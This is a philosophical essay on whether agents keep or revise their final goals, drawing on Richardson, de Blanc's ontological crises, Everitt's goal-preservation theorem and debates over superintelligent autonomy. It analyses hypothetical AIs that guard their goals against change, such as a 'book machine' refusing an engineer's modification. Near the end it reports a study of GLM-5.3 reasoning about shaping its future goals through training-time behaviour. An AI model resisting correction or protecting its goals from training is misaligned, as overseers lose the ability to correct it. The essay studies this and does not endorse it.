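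Southan accepts that there may be other reasons to expect agents to keep their goals. One is that people may build agents that choose whatever scores best by their present goal, as the realistic chess player does. Means-rationality allows such an agent to drop its goal, but the agent will do so only if dropping it scores best by that goal. An agent that dropped its goal for no reason would not have learned anything either. To revise a goal for a reason, an agent would need a more complex goal than the book machine's.

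### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, in his example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai challenged this in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). David Wiggins later argued that Aristotle's phrase covers more than means, since deciding what an end would consist in also contributes to it. The doctor may have to work out what would count as healing a patient who can't be cured. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson made this kind of specification part of a general account of how people reason about what they want for its own sake.

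Suppose Vera runs a library and wants it to be a good one. She has never thought much about what this means, and she judges it by the number of loans. One year she spends the whole budget on popular thrillers. Loans double, but the students who came for chemistry textbooks stop coming. Vera doesn't think the library has improved. She decides that a good library offers people what they can't easily get elsewhere, and she changes what she buys.

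Vera could do this because she recognized a failure that was a success by her measure. A machine whose final goal was the number of loans would have ordered more thrillers. The argument for goal preservation doesn't apply to her, because it holds only if an agent's present goal already ranks the options. Her goal didn't rank a library full of thrillers against one with textbooks until she had thought about it.

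Has Vera revised her goal or only understood it better? Richardson requires that whatever satisfies the more specific end also satisfies the original one. By that test, she has kept her goal and given up a measure of it, much like the doctor who had taken the absence of complaints for health. But "a good library" could also have meant a quiet place to study, or a noisy one where neighbours meet. If nothing in her original goal favoured one of these, she has added something to it by choosing, not merely discovered what she had wanted all along.

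She can't conclude in this way that a good library was not worth wanting, because every specification she considers is a specification of a good library. At most, she could find that none of them fits. Someone who wants to get even with a dead rival may go through the possible acts of revenge and find that none is what he had in mind. He then has a reason to stop trying, but he may go on wishing that revenge were possible.

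### Ends that get in each other's way

People usually have several final goals, but arguments for convergence often leave this out. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these arguments treat an intelligent agent as an optimizer with one overriding goal, whereas agents with several goals have to make trade-offs or even choose at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if staying in operation helps a machine achieve one of its goals, it doesn't necessarily help with the whole set, because that depends on what the other goals are and how much they weigh. Likewise, keeping a goal may help an agent achieve that goal without helping with the whole set.

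Suppose a curator wants old watercolours to last and wants people to see them, but light fades the paint. She scores her success at each goal from 0 to 100 and takes the average. If she shows the pictures for a few weeks a year, she may score 60 on each, for an average of 60. If she kept them all in dark storage, she would score 100 and 0, for an average of 50. So she keeps both goals. But if moving the pictures damaged them so badly, and made the exhibitions so poor, that she could score only 40 on each, keeping them in storage would be better. She might then do well to stop caring about visitors, if the wish to please them kept tempting her to show the pictures.

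She would be giving up a final goal for a reason that came from her own goals. But she would still decide by the same weighted average, so that average is in effect her final goal. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to an agent with fixed weights like these, just as it does to the chess player.

If she has no fixed weights, the conflict may force her to ask why she wants the pictures to last. She imagines them perfectly preserved in a vault that nobody will ever open again, and finds she doesn't care whether they survive there. She concludes that she wants them to last for the people who will look at them in a hundred years, so she opens the gallery a little less often.

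If she always cared about the pictures for the sake of those future visitors, she now understands herself better. If she used to love the pictures for themselves, she has revised a final goal by turning it into a means. She may be unable to tell which happened, and perhaps there was no fact about why she cared before she thought of the vault.

However she describes it, she corrected the goal of preservation because she also cared about viewers, not on the basis of that goal alone. A colleague with the same two goals might imagine the same vault, feel glad that the pictures were safe, and decide that exhibitions had only ever been a way of paying for storage. The conflict gave both curators a reason to think again, but each had to decide which goal to judge by the other. An agent with only one final goal has no second goal to judge it by.

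### When a goal's concepts stop fitting the world

Agents also have to describe their goals in terms of things they believe exist, and they may learn that the world doesn't contain those things. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of a machine with the physics of 1850 whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as a matter of how fast atoms move. If it then learned quantum physics, its new model of the world might not include atoms as clearly defined objects, and it would have to work out what its goal now required. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists.

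De Blanc proposes to translate the goal. If U₀ is the agent's utility function in the old model and φ matches each state of the new model with states of the old one, the new utility function is:

U₁(new state) = U₀(φ(new state))

Where φ spreads a new state over several old ones, the agent takes the average.

De Blanc tries this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. He looks for the matching that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a step there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as from the new model directly. It should also expect to see the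 same things. A computer search found several matchings, and the best of ten runs gave the one in this table. The last row, which has a different goal, follows from the same matching.

| Place in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching place in the old one | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

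The agent that wanted the right end still wants the right end, which matches most people's intuitions. An agent that wanted the second place now assigns half the full value to the middle of the corridor, even though its old corridor had no middle place and so it had never had a view about one.

Even in the easy case, the old goal doesn't settle what the agent should do. In the old corridor, the right end was also the place three steps from the left end. If the agent had wanted to be three steps from the left end, perhaps because there was a lamp there, it should now stand in the fourth place rather than at the right end. De Blanc mentions this answer but finds it a bit implausible. While the agent believed the corridor had four places, it had no reason to distinguish the two goals, but the discovery forces it to choose. De Blanc chooses by comparing the structure of the two models, but the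 old goal didn't require the agent to use that method.

Doctors could once treat keeping a patient alive and keeping her heart beating as the same goal, because a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then her heart stopped. Ventilators made it possible to keep such a patient's heart beating. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors count the permanent loss of brain function as death, even if a machine kept the heart going. Some people thought this stated what doctors had always meant by death, and others thought it changed the meaning so that hospitals could free beds and obtain organs. A doctor who wanted only to keep her patients alive could not have settled the dispute by consulting that goal, since the dispute was about what the goal was.

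So learning facts can change the content of an agent's goal, even if the agent never wanted to change it. This can happen only if the goal concerns things in the agent's model of the world and the agent can replace that model. De Blanc points out that an agent that cares only about the signals it receives avoids the crisis, because the possible signals stay the same. Before switching an agent on, programmers could also translate its goal into every model it might adopt. The agent would then have a complete goal from the start, and would only be looking up what it wanted.

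Sometimes the old concept matches nothing. A farmer who sacrifices oxen to please the god of the harvest may learn that there is no such god. He could stop, or keep the feast because it brings the village together. Neither would please the god, so he has lost his original goal. He has learned that he can't achieve it, but not that pleasing the god would have been worthless if the god had existed.

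### A goal that may be mistaken

Some agents treat their goal as their current best guess about something, and accept that the guess could be wrong. Suppose a trustee manages money that a woman left to her town, and her will does not make clear what the money is for. The trustee thinks there is a 70% chance that she wanted to fund scholarships and a 30% chance that she wanted to fund a hospital. A box of her letters would settle the question. The trustee can open the box or spend the money on scholarships right away.

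If he wants to do what the founder wanted, he should open the box, because reading the letters would raise his chance of getting it right from 70% to 100%.

Suppose that his final goal is scholarships, and that someone has arranged for him to adopt the goal of building a hospital if the letters favor it. The letters can then only do harm, judged by his present goal.

| The trustee's final goal | Chance of achieving it if he opens the letters | Chance if he leaves them sealed |
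|---|---|---|
| Whatever the founder wanted | 100% | 70% |
| Scholarships | 70% | 100% |

Both trustees would start by paying for scholarships, and both might end up building a hospital, but the first seeks out the evidence while the second burns the box. Everitt and colleagues describe this problem for agents whose utility function changes as they learn. A realistic agent of this kind will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It will go on learning willingly only if its utility function stays the same and refers to something it doesn't yet know.

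The first trustee has revised the goal he was working towards for a good reason. But his deeper aim of carrying out the founder's wishes is unchanged, like the aim in Hegel that knowledge should match its object. If the letters show that she wanted a hospital that turned poor people away, he will build that. To object, he would have to care about her wishes only as a guide to something further, such as what is good for the town.

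He might then go further and aim at whatever is worth doing, without claiming to know what that is. He couldn't find this out from a box of letters, so he would have to start from the judgements he is surest of and choose some procedure for improving them. He would face the same difficulties as Ines and the guild master, but all his current beliefs about what is worth doing would be open to correction.

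Scholarships could still have been his final goal, even if one objects that he pursued them only as part of doing something worthwhile. A woman can play the cello for its own sake, because she loves it, and still be ready to stop if she came to think it was a waste of her life. She plays on condition that it is worth loving. People hold many of their final goals in this way, and such a goal can turn out to be wrong without ever having been a means to anything else.

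Here a final goal can change for a reason. But that reason comes from the woman's concern that her life should not go to waste, and someone who loved the cello without that concern would have no reason to ask the question. The book machine could not acquire such a concern by its own reasoning either. If an engineer offered to make it care whether books were worth saving, it would decline because it might then repair fewer books.

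### Will reflective agents outgrow the goals they were given?

Some writers expect sufficiently intelligent machines to abandon their original goals. Steve Petersen argues in "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017) that people can't write down complex goals in full, so a superintelligent machine would have to learn them, and therefore reason about its own goals. He adds that it would see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. He concludes that its reasoning could be ethical in nature.

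The first part of this argument is plausible for a machine like Vera or the first trustee, whose goal leaves something to find out. The second part is much weaker. A machine might agree that the line between its future self and a stranger is blurred, and still not care about the goals of either. The book machine wants its future self to have the same goal because this will save books, and it would overrule a future self that preferred gardens. If the line is blurred, it has as much reason to treat its future self as a tool as to treat the stranger as a partner. Petersen's argument works only if the machine already has some respect for other agents' goals.

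In "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig starts from the older meaning of autonomy, giving oneself the law. He thinks the usual argument for goal preservation relies on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. He argues that an agent with general intelligence may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

De Blanc's corridor example supports Totschnig against anyone who thinks that a reflective agent's final goal can never change. But it also shows that learning something important about the world may change a goal very little, since the agent that wanted to reach the right-hand end of the corridor still wanted to reach it afterwards. When a better understanding does change a goal, as with the concept of death, the agent has to decide how to carry the goal over, and it may do so badly. Totschnig claims only that such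 changes may happen, and this modest claim seems correct.

*Hegel and the AI Mind* (2025), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, raises the bolder possibility that higher intelligences "invariably pursue freedom for its own sake", because moral autonomy is inherent in the logic of a self-conscious mind. On this view, a machine might reach freedom through introspection even if its designers had specified its values perfectly. The essay appeals to Hegel and to Kant, who thought that rational beings must give themselves the moral law.

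"Invariably" is hard to defend. The realistic chess player can represent its own goal, know that a programmer chose it and predict exactly how it would behave with a different one, and it uses this knowledge to keep the goal it has. A defender could say that the program isn't truly self-conscious, but if self-consciousness includes wanting to choose one's own goals, the thesis is true by definition, and we would still have to ask which machines are self-conscious in that sense.

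Hegel's own arguments fit poorly with the idea that an agent can revise a final goal by that goal alone. In the *Phenomenology*, people cannot become fully self-conscious through introspection alone, because they need others to recognize them. The essay mentions his reading of the French Revolution, in which the modern idea of "abstract freedom" led to the Terror. He argued that people who reject every given institution in the name of freedom have nothing definite to build and can only go on destroying. A machine that pursued freedom for its own sake might likewise reject the goal its designers gave it without having any reason to choose another.

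Present AI systems offer a little evidence, and more of it concerns keeping goals than revising them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report on tests of the language model at the safety lab Apollo Research. Without prompting, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce whatever it did now, and it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be later. It seemed to believe that its developers shared the goals it was protecting, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Their best guess, given in a longer version of the report, is that the habit grew out of the model's attempts to work out what training would reward, so it may not reflect any settled goal. Anthropic describes the values it wants its Claude models to have in *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls the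 "final authority" on its vision for them. Yet it expects that parts of the document may later look "deeply wrong in retrospect" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). The January 2026 text also invites Claude to question anything in it and to tell Anthropic where it disagrees after reflection. This resembles the first trustee's attitude to the scholarships, except that Anthropic decides what to do about the disagreement. The document states Anthropic's hopes, and the company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match them.
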